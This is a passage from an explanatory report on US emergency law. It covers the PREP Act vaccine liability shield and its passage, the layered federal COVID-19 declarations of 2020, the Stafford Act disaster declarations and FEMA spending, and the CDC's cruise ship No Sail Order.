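Plaintiffs can sue for willful misconduct only in the federal district court in Washington, DC. They must set out detailed facts about each act of misconduct, swear to the complaint, and attach medical records and a statement from a doctor who has not treated the injured person. They cannot demand documents from the defendant until the court has ruled on any motion to dismiss. Three judges hear the early motions, and a defendant who loses a motion claiming immunity can appeal immediately. If the plaintiff wins, the court subtracts from the award whatever health insurance or public programs have paid. More than 15 years after the Act passed, Lipp found that no court had interpreted its definition of willful misconduct.

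### One patient's claim

Suppose the secretary has declared pandemic influenza a credible risk and extended the liability shield to a new, FDA-licensed vaccine for everyone in the country. A teacher gets the vaccine at a chain pharmacy. She develops severe nerve damage, spends two months in the hospital and cannot return to work. She later learns that the manufacturer skipped a purity test and that the pharmacist ignored her warning about an earlier reaction.

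The vaccine is a covered countermeasure, and she received it during the declared period for the declared disease. The manufacturer, the pharmacy chain and the pharmacist are covered persons. Her medical bills, lost wages and pain count as losses. In an ordinary lawsuit she would have to prove that the vaccine caused her injury, but proving that would bring her claim within the immunity. A state court would have to dismiss her case against all three defendants, even if skipping the test was grossly negligent. She also could not sue the federal government instead, as people could after the swine flu campaign.

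If Congress has funded the government's compensation program, she must first apply to it. The program, now called the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), can pay medical costs and lost income for serious injuries, but not for pain or lawyers' fees. If it refuses her claim, she cannot appeal to a court. If it offers her money and she accepts, she gives up the right to sue.

If she turns down the offer, or the program has not decided within 240 days, she can file a willful misconduct suit in Washington. Her case against the manufacturer will fail unless federal officials have already penalized the company for skipping the test. She has no case against the pharmacist, who was careless but had no wrongful purpose, so the compensation program is her only realistic hope of payment. If the vaccine had only made her ill at home for two weeks, she would probably have had no remedy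 for her lost wages, because both the program and the suit require a serious injury.

### How the Act passed

In early November 2005, President Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, in a plan that included a liability shield for vaccine manufacturers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *GOP's Flu Plan Would Shield Makers*, Senate Majority Leader Bill Frist wanted to attach the shield to a must-pass spending bill, which would avoid committee hearings and a separate floor debate. Meanwhile, members of the Senate health committee were negotiating a bipartisan version. Senator Christopher Dodd said in the Congressional Record for December 21, 2005, that he and Senator Edward Kennedy had proposed pairing protection from frivolous lawsuits with fair compensation. He said the talks had made significant progress before Republican leaders abandoned them.

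The terms were still changing in December. Insurance Journal's *Lawmakers Negotiate Liability Protections for Flu Vaccine Manufacturers* (2005) described a ten-page draft that would have capped pain-and-suffering damages at $250,000 and let the health secretary decide whether willful misconduct had occurred. The final text had no such cap and left that decision to a court, subject to the enforcement requirement that protects manufacturers.

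Obey gave the fullest account of how the text got into the bill. House and Senate negotiators finished work on the defense spending bill at 6 p.m. on Sunday, December 18, with an oral and written understanding that it would contain no liability protection. About four hours later, Frist went to the House side of the Capitol and insisted on adding more than 40 pages that the negotiators had never seen. The Speaker of the House, Dennis Hastert, supported him. The House passed the bill the next day and the Senate on December 21, and it became law on December 30. Senators forced the removal of another contentious provision that would have allowed oil drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge, but the liability shield stayed. In a statement in the Congressional Record (2005), one senator who backed the defense bill said the shield had passed only because senators wanted to support the troops.

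Frist had announced his general aim weeks earlier, but no committee had held a hearing or a vote on the final text. Frist said that injured people would be "fairly compensated", yet the Act created a compensation fund without putting any money in it, as CIDRAP News' *Pandemic funding, liability shield clear Congress* (2005) reported. Critics in Congress objected to the empty fund as much as to the immunity. Obey and Senators Robert Byrd and Hillary Clinton all accepted that vaccine manufacturers needed some protection.

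Some opponents overstated how much the shield covered. Senator Joe Biden said a company could escape liability simply by reporting an injury within seven days, but that defense protects only health workers and program planners, and only if they also followed government recommendations. Kennedy said the secretary could call arthritis an epidemic to end the pending lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx. No court could have overruled the secretary on whether arthritis was an emergency, but immunity covers only use during the declared period, so the secretary would have had to backdate the declaration by years. HHS did backdate its COVID-19 declaration, though only by about five weeks.

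In early 2006, 21 Democrats in Congress proposed narrowing the law, according to JURIST's *Vaccine liability law changes proposed by Democrats* (2006). That May, the advocacy group Public Citizen called for the law's repeal. Congress did neither, and in 2013 and 2020 it amended the law to cover more kinds of products.

### Whether manufacturers needed immunity

Supporters argued that immunity would bring companies into vaccine making, a business they had been leaving. A senator blamed lawsuits for cutting the number of flu vaccine manufacturers from about 20 to two (Congressional Record, 2004). A pandemic vaccine also carries unusual legal risks. Hundreds of millions of people may receive it within months, so even a very rare side effect will injure many of them, and many others will fall ill by coincidence and blame the vaccine. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Vaccine Liability*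 supported the shield as a good first step but said that Congress would also have to improve compensation.

Opponents answered that companies were already supplying what the government needed. Obey pointed out that Sanofi Pasteur, the only domestic manufacturer of flu vaccine, had signed contracts for an avian flu vaccine and delivered some, and that Roche was trying to sell more of its antiviral drug Tamiflu for the national stockpile. Public Citizen's *Drug Industry, Sen. Frist and the White House Conspired to Obtain Broad* (2006) used internal documents from a biotechnology trade group to show that lobbyists had met White House officials and Frist's staff about the shield. The companies knew best what would make them withdraw, but they also had an obvious reason to exaggerate how likely they were to do so.

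The 1976 swine flu campaign is better evidence than either side's claims in 2005, because manufacturers did hold back their vaccine. It supports giving manufacturers some protection, but not necessarily a shield as broad as the PREP Act's. The manufacturers in 1976 accepted responsibility for their own negligence, but wanted protection from awards when they had done nothing wrong and from the cost of defending baseless suits. The PREP Act also protected companies that had been negligent or even reckless.

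Supporters could reply that an exception for negligence would have allowed most of the same lawsuits. The jury in *Reyes* had found against a company that included a warning with its vaccine, and the insurers' main worry was legal costs, which a company must pay even when it wins. This is a good reason to keep injured people from suing companies, but not to leave them with no one else to sue. The 1976 and 2002 laws had protected companies by making the government the defendant. Public Citizen noted that the government could also agree by contract to cover a company's losses beyond its insurance. A National Academies book on vaccine supply suggested federally backed insurance, like the scheme Congress had created for nuclear reactors. All of these would have cost taxpayers more, and perhaps much more after a serious mistake.

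The two sides also disagreed about how the shield compared with the smallpox law. Frist's aides told The New York Times that their measure was more restrictive (*Legal Shield for Vaccine Makers Is Inserted Into Military Bill*). Obey said it denied the right to sue more sweepingly. Both had a point, because the PREP Act left companies exposed to suits for willful misconduct, while the smallpox law made them completely immune but let an injured person sue the government.

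Dodd also warned that people might refuse a vaccine if they knew they could not count on compensation for an injury. An emergency program needs companies to make the product and people to accept it, and immunity directly helps only with getting it made. He feared that immunity would also reward careless manufacturers at the expense of careful ones. FDA oversight and the threat of losing government contracts reduce that danger, but they do not compensate people who are injured.

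Before COVID-19, HHS secretaries issued PREP Act declarations for pandemic influenza, including the 2009 H1N1 strain, and for Ebola. These declarations did not settle the argument over incentives, because manufacturers had immunity each time and nobody could observe what they would have done without it.

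## How the federal COVID-19 declarations were stacked, January to March 2020

Between January 31 and March 16, 2020, three officials issued declarations under six statutes. Each statute had its own trigger and time limit, and no single declaration could activate every federal emergency power. Some powers required two declarations to be in effect at the same time, and others required none.

### The sequence of declarations

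The first known US case dates from January 20, 2020. On January 29, President Trump announced a coronavirus task force under HHS leadership, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of U.S. Domestic Response to the 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020). On January 31, Health Secretary Alex Azar signed a determination under Section 319. In a single sentence, Azar (2020) cited confirmed cases and found that a public health emergency "exists and has existed since January 27, 2020, nationwide".

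Azar's next declaration, on February 4, concerned diagnostic tests. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA authorize the emergency use of products it has not approved. Before the FDA can do so in a disease outbreak, according to HHS's *Determination of Public Health Emergency* (2020), the secretary must determine that there is a public health emergency, or a significant potential for one, that could affect national security or US citizens living abroad. The secretary must then declare that circumstances justify the emergency use of a type of product.

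The CDC had asked the FDA to authorize its coronavirus test, so Azar's first declaration covered only tests. HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2020), published on April 1, added drugs and biological products, which include vaccines. It relied on the same February 4 determination.

On March 10, Azar signed the PREP Act declaration that gave makers and providers of COVID-19 products immunity from lawsuits. It appeared in the *Federal Register* on March 17 and applied retroactively from February 4.

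Trump signed two declarations on March 13. *Proclamation 9994* (2020) declared a national emergency beginning on March 1 and reported 1,645 infected people in 47 states. The *Letter to Federal Agencies on an Emergency Determination* (2020) declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act. A governor normally requests such a declaration, but Section 501(b) of the Act lets the president act alone when the emergency is mainly a federal responsibility. Presidents had rarely used that section, and never for the whole country. Trump argued that the virus had come from abroad and that only the federal government could coordinate a response of this size. He also invited governors to request major disaster declarations, which can release more kinds of aid.

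On March 16, Jovita Carranza, the head of the Small Business Administration (SBA), began issuing declarations that made loans available to businesses losing income because of the pandemic.

| Statute | Who signed, and when | Trigger | What it released | Built-in expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service Act, Section 319 | Azar, January 31 (effective January 27) | A public health emergency, which the Act does not define | Modest HHS powers over grants, staffing and deadlines; one of the two declarations needed for Section 1135 waivers | 90 days, renewable |
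| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, Section 564 | Azar, February 4 | A public health emergency, or significant potential for one, that could affect national security or US citizens abroad | FDA power to authorize unapproved tests | No date in the notice |
| PREP Act | Azar, March 10 (effective February 4) | A public health emergency, or a credible risk of one | Immunity from lawsuits over COVID-19 products | October 1, 2024, or earlier for some activities, plus 12 months to wind down |
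| National Emergencies Act | Trump, March 13 (effective March 1) | A national emergency, which the Act does not define | The other declaration needed for Section 1135 waivers; later, seven more powers | One year, renewable |
| Stafford Act, Section 501(b) | Trump, March 13 | An emergency that is mainly a federal responsibility | Federal payment of 75 percent of the cost of emergency protective measures | None |
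| Small Business Act | Carranza, from March 16 | A governor's certification that at least five small businesses had suffered substantial economic injury | Loans of up to $2 million | Nine months to apply, later extended |

### Section 1135 waivers and other dependencies

The main power that needed two declarations was the waiver of Medicare and Medicaid rules under Section 1135, which requires both a presidential declaration and a Section 319 determination. From January 31 to March 13, the secretary had only the Section 319 determination.

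Azar issued the waivers within hours of Trump's proclamation. They took effect at 6 p.m. on March 15, covered conduct back to March 1, and ran for 60 days unless extended, according to the National Law Review's *HHS Issues Section 1135 Waiver, and CMS Issues Blanket Waivers* (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *Section 1135 Waivers and COVID-19* (2020) lists the rules the secretary can relax, including standards for hospitals and nursing homes, penalties for sending emergency patients elsewhere, and limits on doctors referring patients to businesses in which they have a financial interest. HHS waived many of the hospital and nursing home standards for all providers nationwide. For some other rules, such as those on emergency patients, providers had to seek approval case by case.

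Congress had already removed the double requirement for remote consultations. Medicare generally paid for these only if the patient took part from an approved site, such as a clinic. According to the law firm King & Spalding, a law that Trump signed on March 6 let the secretary waive that rule during the COVID-19 emergency based on the Section 319 determination alone. Patients could then speak to a doctor from home, whether or not they had COVID-19.

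The emergency use and PREP Act declarations did not depend on Section 319. In 2013, Congress dropped the requirement that the secretary make a Section 319 determination before declaring an emergency that would let the FDA authorize unapproved products. Azar also made a new finding for the PREP Act, which HHS's *Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act for Medical Countermeasures* (2020) calls "separate and apart" from the January Section 319 determination.

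Part of the PREP Act immunity depended on a separate emergency declaration. People working under a federal contract, grant or other agreement had immunity without one. Others could qualify if a public agency authorized their work as part of its response, but only after a local, state or federal official had declared an emergency that called for immediate use of the products. An emergency use declaration did not normally count. This second kind of immunity ended with that emergency or on October 1, 2024, whichever came first, apart from the wind-down period.

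FEMA and Congress then tied some payments and benefits to the Section 319 emergency, links that the original statutes did not contain. Lee and colleagues report that FEMA at first limited its payments for some work, such as emergency medical care and food distribution, to the duration of that emergency. Congress used the emergency in its relief laws to set how long certain benefits would last.

### Powers that needed no declaration

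On January 31, six weeks before he declared a national emergency on March 13, Trump restricted entry by foreign nationals who had recently been in China. Before the declaration, HHS also quarantined Americans evacuated from abroad. Trump's Stafford Act letter cited the permanent law that lets federal health officials act to stop diseases from entering the country or spreading between states.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry to prioritize government needs, was also available from the start. The timing was up to Trump, who invoked it for medical supplies on March 18. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president can use the act without declaring an emergency, although a national emergency waives some of its requirements.

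Trump's national emergency proclamation invoked only Section 1135, one of 117 sections of federal law that a president could potentially activate. Orders in late March and April added seven more sections, which covered military reservists, the Coast Guard, advance payments to veterans' health contractors, and deadlines for importers to pay customs duties.

### What caused the delays

In the six weeks between Azar's determination and Trump's two declarations, HHS could not issue general Section 1135 waivers, and FEMA could not reimburse states under the Stafford Act. The delay was mainly the president's decision. The National Emergencies Act sets no minimum number of cases and requires nobody else's consent, so Trump could have signed a proclamation on January 31. The nationwide Stafford Act emergency was legally riskier because it had no precedent, but the virus's foreign origin, a large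 part of Trump's justification, was already known in January.

There were reasons to wait before declaring a national emergency. Few hospitals had many COVID-19 patients in February, so an early declaration might have caused alarm for little practical benefit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19*, the only earlier national emergency declaration over a health issue was President Obama's for H1N1 influenza. He issued it in October 2009, about six months after the health secretary's determination.

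Backdating also limited the harm. The Section 1135 waivers excused breaches as far back as March 1, and FEMA agreed to pay eligible costs from January 20. But backdating cannot give people the confidence to act earlier. A hospital administrator who does not know that a waiver is coming will probably keep following the rule, and a governor unsure of repayment may spend less.

The statutes caused two delays. Existing law did not let HHS waive Medicare's restrictions on remote consultations, and the SBA began accepting states' requests for pandemic loans only after Congress had deemed the coronavirus a disaster. The March 6 law fixed both problems. The SBA's rules still required evidence of losses from at least five businesses in a county, a test better suited to a flood than to a nationwide outbreak, but the agency dropped that requirement within days of its first declarations.

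Azar's determination provided no money. HHS redirected existing funds in late January, and the first pandemic spending law was the same March 6 act, five weeks after the determination. An earlier national emergency declaration would not have provided that money, but an earlier Stafford Act declaration would have helped states by opening FEMA's separate disaster fund.

The slow start to testing had more to do with technical failure and FDA policy than with a missing declaration. The FDA could authorize tests for emergency use from February 4, but the CDC's first kits contained a faulty component, and most state laboratories could not use them until the end of the month. The emergency use declaration may even have slowed other laboratories. The FDA had generally let laboratories use tests they developed themselves without its approval, but in a declared emergency it expected them to seek authorization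 first. On February 29 it allowed qualified laboratories to start testing while they prepared their applications. Supplies then became the constraint. In September 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that shortages of swabs, chemicals and tubes were still contributing to late results.

### Which agency was in charge

Confusion about leadership began inside HHS, before any presidential declaration. In early 2020 the government flew Americans home from China and elsewhere. The Administration for Children and Families, a division of HHS, was supposed to lead such operations, but HHS divisions did not know who should take charge. More than a year later, they still disagreed about who had led, according to a GAO investigation reported in Government Executive (2021). The failures put evacuees, federal staff and the public at risk.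 GAO recommended that HHS clarify agencies' roles in its plans and hold exercises to test them.

The declarations of March 13 complicated the relationship between FEMA and HHS. In his letter, Trump told FEMA to coordinate disaster aid "subject to" the role of HHS as lead agency, and FEMA's own announcement that day also described HHS as the lead (FEMA, 2020). On March 19, Trump put FEMA in charge. *FEMA’s Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* (Lee, Horn and colleagues, 2022) found no earlier case of FEMA leading the response to a public health incident, and found that the change also went against the main scenarios in federal pandemic plans.

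The Stafford Act did not require the switch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Stafford Act Emergency Declaration for COVID-19* explains that disaster aid supplements the work of HHS and does not displace its powers. FEMA had regional offices and experience in moving supplies to states, which made a practical case for putting it in charge. But HHS and FEMA had adapted their joint response plan for COVID-19 on March 13, and the plan did not provide for the change of leader that came six days later.

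The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, examined the consequences in *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021). The report concluded that FEMA lacked clear strategic guidance on who did what, and that its failure to update its plans hindered coordination. In January 2020, an HHS report on Crimson Contagion, a 2019 pandemic exercise, had already recommended that HHS and FEMA make sure their plans set out key roles and responsibilities.

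Better software and training would have helped with some of the problems the inspector general found, whichever agency was in charge. About 9 percent of the supply requests in FEMA's tracking system from January to March 2020 were duplicates, which inflated the apparent need. One state asked for 6 million N95 masks on March 28. FEMA approved 4.5 million and recorded delivering 1.4 million, but its officials could not tell auditors what had happened to the rest of the order.

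HHS was slow to settle its division of work with FEMA. In September 2020, GAO recommended that the two agencies immediately document their roles in managing medical supplies. The Associated Press (2022) reported that when GAO added HHS's leadership of health emergencies to its list of high-risk federal programs in January 2022, it said HHS had still not acted on GAO's supply recommendations. As of April 2024, 220 of GAO's 428 COVID-19 recommendations to federal agencies remained open.

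### How much backup the stack provided

Because the declarations were separate, some emergency powers could survive if a court struck down one declaration or an official ended it. Either of Trump's declarations could support the Section 1135 waivers. Azar relied on the national emergency, so a court ruling against the unprecedented Stafford Act declaration would have cut off FEMA's aid but left the waivers in place. The FDA could also have continued authorizing tests if the Section 319 determination had ended. Where immunity required an emergency declaration, a state or local one could be enough, and 32 states had declared emergencies by March 13.

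On the health side, the waivers depended solely on the secretary's determination. If the secretary had let it lapse after 90 days, hospitals across the country would have lost their waivers even with both of Trump's declarations still in force.

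## Disaster declarations for all fifty states, 2020–2023

President Trump's nationwide Stafford Act emergency of March 13, 2020 made only one kind of aid available, a 75 percent reimbursement for emergency protective measures such as medical care and temporary shelter. Most other aid required a major disaster declaration, which a president cannot issue alone. Between March 20 and April 11, Trump approved one for every state, under a law Congress had written with storms, floods and earthquakes in mind.

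### Two declarations with different triggers

The Act defines an emergency as any occasion when the president determines that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. An epidemic easily fits this definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Declarations for COVID-19 FAQ*, FEMA may spend only $5 million on a single emergency unless the president finds that the danger is immediate and continuing, that more aid is needed at once, and that nobody else will provide it in time. The president must then report to Congress. Trump's order created 57 separate emergencies, so the limit probably applied to each one rather than to the country as a whole.

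Section 501(b) lets the president declare an emergency without a governor's request. Before 2020, presidents had used it mainly after federal property was destroyed, as in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

The trigger for a major disaster is narrower. The event must be a "natural catastrophe" (the Act gives 13 examples, from hurricanes to drought) or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. A governor or tribal leader must request the declaration on the grounds that the response is beyond local resources, and the president must find the damage severe enough to justify it. Spending on a major disaster has no cap, and the declaration can also make available crisis counseling, disaster unemployment benefits, legal services and grants for reducing future risks.

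### Whether an epidemic is a natural catastrophe

All 13 examples involve weather, water or moving earth, so a narrow reading would exclude a virus. The law's history gives that reading some support. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance for Public Health Incidents* (2021) explains that an earlier disaster law had a broader definition, which covered a chlorine barge accident in 1962, and that Congress narrowed it in 1988. From then until 2020, presidents declared emergencies, but not major disasters, for public health incidents such as West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey in 2000 and contaminated water in Flint, Michigan, in 2016. Michigan's governor had asked for a major disaster declaration for Flint, but FEMA replied that the contamination did not meet the definition.

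The broader reading relies on the word "including" before the list, which suggests that the examples are not exhaustive. A deadly new virus is also natural in the ordinary sense of the word. Flint is a weak precedent against this reading because people had caused the contamination. Liu (2009) analyzed the question for Congress during the H1N1 pandemic in *Would an Influenza Pandemic Qualify as a Major Disaster*. By then it was widely accepted that a president could declare an emergency for pandemic influenza, but not that a pandemic could qualify as a major disaster.

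Trump settled the matter in practice by inviting requests and approving them. President Biden followed the same reading in approving two more requests, from the Navajo Nation and the Poarch Band of Creek Indians. Governors had little reason to object to a reading that brought in federal money. But Lee and colleagues point out that a future administration could return to the narrow reading and refuse requests in the next epidemic.

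### From New York to Wyoming

New York requested a major disaster declaration on March 17, 2020, and received it three days later, the first for an infectious disease. Trump approved other states' requests within days. When he approved Wyoming's request on April 11, every state was a major disaster area at once for the first time. Declarations for the District of Columbia, five territories and three tribes eventually brought the total to 59.

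Frank (2020), in *Trump declared every state a disaster. But need remains*, called the approvals "largely symbolic". The only aid every state received was the 75 percent reimbursement already available under the March 13 emergency. Every state had asked for crisis counseling money, but only ten had received it. Pennsylvania, with the seventh-most cases, was still waiting. FEMA had not approved any state's request for legal services, case management, or help with medical and funeral costs. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, said he would have approved counseling everywhere without spending much time on it. At the end of April the FEMA administrator gained authority to approve counseling, and 30 states had it within days.

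Frank was right about the kinds of aid, but the major disaster declarations also gave FEMA access to much more money. In March 2020 its Disaster Relief Fund held more than $41 billion for major disasters and only about $600 million for other purposes, including emergencies. A nationwide response could have quickly exhausted the smaller sum. Later that month Congress added $45 billion and, unsure which kind of declaration FEMA would use, let the agency spend $15 billion of it under either kind.

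FEMA used its Public Assistance program, which reimburses governments and nonprofits, for purposes very different from repairing storm damage. It paid for hotel rooms for homeless people in California, meals from restaurants, and masks and virus tests for schools. From January 2021 it also helped set up several dozen federal vaccination sites.

Aid to individuals was harder to adapt. FEMA can help with rent when a disaster makes someone's home uninhabitable or inaccessible, but not when it makes them lose their income, so a tenant who lost a job in a lockdown could not get rent from FEMA. The Act had once allowed temporary rent and mortgage payments for financial hardship, but Congress removed them in a 2000 law meant to control costs.

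The declarations also gave states money they could spend on projects that had little to do with disease, such as flood protection. Major disaster declarations can bring grants for reducing the risk of future natural hazards, and in August 2021 FEMA set these at 4 percent of each jurisdiction's pandemic aid. The total, $3.46 billion, was the largest for any fiscal year.

### Who paid the remaining quarter

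State and local governments had to spend first and seek reimbursement later, while lockdowns were cutting their tax revenue. In April 2020 the National Governors Association asked FEMA to pay the full cost of protective measures, but FEMA did not agree to any state's request at that time. The Act sets the federal share at a minimum of 75 percent, so the president could raise it without a new law.

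Biden began raising the federal share of disaster costs on his first full day in office. By early February 2021 he had raised it to 100 percent for eligible work, backdated to January 20, 2020. He extended full reimbursement several times, the last time to July 1, 2022. The federal share was then 90 percent until May 11, 2023 (FORVIS, *Are You Ready*, 2023).

Full reimbursement helped governments that had struggled to pay their share, but it also removed a check on spending, because a state that pays a quarter of the bill has a reason to ask whether a project is worth the money. According to GAO's *FEMA's COVID-19 Assistance* (2024), requests surged after the rate rose. Officials in one state said they had used up other sources of funding first and had not applied until then. The increase therefore probably moved some costs from other budgets to FEMA as well as paying for more work.

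### Lost wages and funeral costs

On August 8, 2020, with Congress deadlocked over unemployment aid, Trump told FEMA to spend up to $44 billion from the Disaster Relief Fund on people who had lost work. The program, called Lost Wages Assistance, gave states grants to add $300 a week to unemployment benefits for several weeks. States had to pay a quarter of the program's cost. South Dakota and American Samoa did not take part.

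The Stafford Act's unemployment program covered only people who could not get regular benefits, and it could not be used to top up those benefits. FEMA instead used a provision for "other needs", which usually pays for things like lost belongings, medical bills and funerals. It awarded $42.85 billion in grants, more than six times what it had spent under that provision since 2002.

The program got money to unemployed people quickly, which FEMA counted as a success. It also let a president use disaster funds to get around a disagreement in Congress over a different policy. Congress had appropriated the money for a range of disasters, without expecting this use. Lee and colleagues warned that support for disaster relief could suffer if the fund came to look like a "slush fund" for whichever administration was in office.

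Funeral aid had a firmer basis because Congress ordered it. A December 2020 law covered funeral expenses through the end of that year, and a March 2021 law removed the cutoff. The federal government paid the full cost. FEMA opened a call center on April 12, 2021, and families could claim for COVID-19 deaths as far back as January 20, 2020. By July, FEMA had paid more than $710 million to over 107,000 people, or roughly $6,600 each.

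### When every state needs help

FEMA usually has to move supplies into a damaged area, but in spring 2020 the whole country was short of masks, ventilators and tests, so sending more to one state left less for the others. A federal group that included FEMA and HHS decided how to divide protective equipment, using data from the largest medical distributors and a new allocation tool. FEMA said it examined requests closely because state and local officials overestimated their needs. Officials who expected to receive only part of a request had an obvious reason to inflate it.

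Members of Congress complained that the public could not see how FEMA made these decisions. Hospitals and local officials also accused federal agencies of seizing shipments they had ordered. FEMA denied this. In some cases, suppliers may have filled federal orders first, as the Defense Production Act can require, but the act does not require the government to disclose such orders, so outsiders could not easily check whether this had happened. The worst shortages eased fairly soon, and by August 2020 seven of the eight states GAO interviewed said supplies of protective equipment had improved.

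In an ordinary disaster, unaffected states can send crews and take in evacuees. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush declared emergencies in all but three states, most of which needed federal money because they were hosting people from the Gulf Coast. In 2020, by contrast, every state had its own outbreak to deal with, and federal staff could not fully make up for the lack of outside help. In August 2021, FEMA told states to try other options, including recalling retired health workers, before requesting federal medical staff.

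By October 2020, the Atlantic hurricane season had reached its 25th named storm, and the country had recorded more than 46,000 wildfires that year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Every State Declared Federal Disaster Areas During COVID-19 but Other Natural Disasters* describes how the agency had to redesign its online disaster map because the nationwide COVID-19 shading hid the other disasters.

In June 2020, FEMA cited the approaching hurricane and fire seasons as one reason for reducing its pandemic work. It had 2,245 of its 20,831 employees working on the pandemic on July 22, so most of its staff were nominally available for other disasters. FEMA was less prepared than it looks from these numbers, since GAO had found staffing shortages and unreliable records of employees' qualifications.

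Pandemic spending continued to draw on money needed for other disasters well after the worst of the crisis. In August 2023 the Disaster Relief Fund ran so low that FEMA paused new commitments that were not essential to saving or sustaining lives. States, tribes and territories waited longer for reimbursement until Congress provided more money that autumn. FEMA was still committing about $15 billion to COVID-19 that fiscal year, though this was not the only drain on the fund. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, Representative Chip Roy complained that pandemic spending would weaken FEMA's response to hurricanes for years, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

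### Closing the incident period and counting the cost

A Stafford Act declaration has no expiry date. FEMA sets an incident period, the dates when the disaster began and ended, and pays only for costs linked to that period. The incident periods for Hurricanes Sandy, Harvey, Irma and Maria each lasted a month or less. For COVID-19, FEMA set the period from January 20, 2020 to May 11, 2023, almost 40 months. It announced the closing date on February 9, 2023, with 90 days' notice, after the Biden administration had decided when to end the public health and national emergencies (FEMA 2023).

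Payments continued after that date. Families could claim funeral costs incurred up to September 30, 2025, and FEMA expected to keep settling governments' claims until August 2026.

According to GAO, FEMA had committed $125.3 billion under the COVID-19 declarations by March 2024, more than for any of the five costliest hurricanes. About $77.1 billion was for Public Assistance and $40.6 billion was for individuals, mostly to replace lost wages. New York, Texas and California accounted for about 45 percent of the total. FEMA expected the final cost to reach $171.6 billion, almost ten times its first estimate of $17.6 billion.

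In fiscal year 2021, FEMA initially estimated $7.7 billion for COVID-19 but committed $34.5 billion. FEMA normally estimates a disaster's cost from physical damage and past experience, but in 2020 it had no damage to inspect and no comparable event. Policy changes, including full reimbursement and the lost wages program, also raised the cost.

In July 2024, GAO recommended that FEMA document what it had learned about estimating the cost of catastrophes, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation. FEMA officials had told GAO they did not expect another pandemic, and the department argued that hurricanes were much more likely and that FEMA now had real spending data. GAO replied that another nationwide or long-lasting disaster could cause the same problems even if it was not a pandemic. The spending data will help, but they reflect choices made by two presidents, and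 a future president could choose differently.

Lee and colleagues describe several ways Congress could resolve the uncertainty over the law. It could add infectious disease to the definition of a major disaster, exclude it, or direct FEMA to measure losses other than damaged buildings. Adding disease would assure governors that they could apply but would not increase the supply of masks or nurses. Excluding it would protect the fund for storms and fires, but states would depend on the more limited emergency aid or on Congress passing a relief law during the outbreak.

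## The order that stopped the cruise industry, 2020–2022

Disaster declarations allowed federal officials to spend money but not to close businesses. On March 14, 2020, the day after President Trump signed his two declarations, CDC director Robert Redfield used a much older quarantine power to stop cruise ships from taking on passengers. The CDC extended this No Sail Order three times and then replaced it with rules for a gradual restart. The first large ship to leave a US port with paying passengers sailed on June 26, 2021, more than 15 months after the shutdown began. The government did not compensate the cruise lines for the lost time.

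### Section 361 and the March order

Redfield acted under Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which dates from 1944. The section's first sentence authorizes regulations that "in his judgment are necessary" to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The health secretary now makes that judgment and has delegated the power to the CDC. The next sentence lists ways to enforce the regulations: inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, destruction of infected animals or articles, "and other measures". Section 365 provides for customs and Coast Guard officers to help with enforcement. Neither section requires a Section 319 determination or any other emergency declaration.

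Two regulations set the conditions for the order. One requires the CDC director to find that state and local measures are not enough to stop a disease from spreading between states. The other requires reason to believe that an arriving ship is or may be infected. Redfield made both findings in the CDC's *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation* (2020).

Redfield had strong evidence that cruise ships were dangerous. More than 700 people had caught the virus on the Diamond Princess, which Japan had quarantined at Yokohama, and an outbreak on the Grand Princess had forced the government to quarantine American passengers on four military bases. The median age on one Grand Princess voyage was 66, and its passengers came from more than 50 countries. Redfield had less evidence for his finding about the states. He did not examine what any particular state had done, and reasoned that no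 state could control an international problem. That was a fair assumption for ships that can leave a state's waters within hours.

The order covered commercial passenger ships with room for at least 250 people, including crew, on overnight trips. These ships could not take on passengers, move between berths or discharge waste without Coast Guard approval. The order took effect on the day Redfield issued it, ten days before it appeared in the *Federal Register*, and no company had a hearing first.

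Agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. In April the CDC said it considered the order an emergency action, not a rule. If a court disagreed, the agency would rely on an exception for cases where delay would harm the public. It also conceded that if the order was a rule, it would be a "major" one, a category that includes rules likely to affect the economy by more than $100 million.

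### The voluntary pause and the extensions

Most of the industry had already stopped. On March 13 the Cruise Lines International Association, whose members made up about 95 percent of the industry, announced a 30-day suspension of cruises from US ports. Federal officials had been talking to the association since early March, so the companies knew the government was considering what to do. The March 14 order exempted any line that suspended its own operations for the same period. So at first it applied only to the few companies that had not paused, and it prevented them from taking customers from those that had.

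The pause stopped new cruises but did not deal with the people already at sea. Over the following weeks cruise lines brought ashore more than 250,000 passengers from over 120 ships. In April about 93,000 crew were still aboard 114 ships in or near US ports, and 15 ships in port or at anchor had known or suspected infections among the crew. The CDC therefore extended the order to every large cruise ship in US waters, including those that had paused voluntarily.

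| Order | In effect from | Latest end date | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Sail Order | March 14, 2020 | April 13, 2020 | Stopped lines that had not paused voluntarily |
| First extension | April 15, 2020 | 100 days after publication | Covered idle ships and required plans to protect crews |
| Second extension | July 16, 2020 | September 30, 2020 | Covered ships abroad that planned to return during the order |
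| Third extension | September 30, 2020 | October 31, 2020 | Kept the ban in place for another month |
| Conditional Sailing Order | October 30, 2020 | November 1, 2021 | Replaced the ban with a staged restart |
| Temporary extension | November 1, 2021 | January 15, 2022 | Kept the restart rules in place over the winter |

From April 2020, each order would also end early if the CDC director rescinded it or the health secretary's Section 319 determination expired. Section 361 did not require the link to that determination. The link let the secretary, but not Congress, the states or the companies, end the shutdown.

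### Crews left aboard
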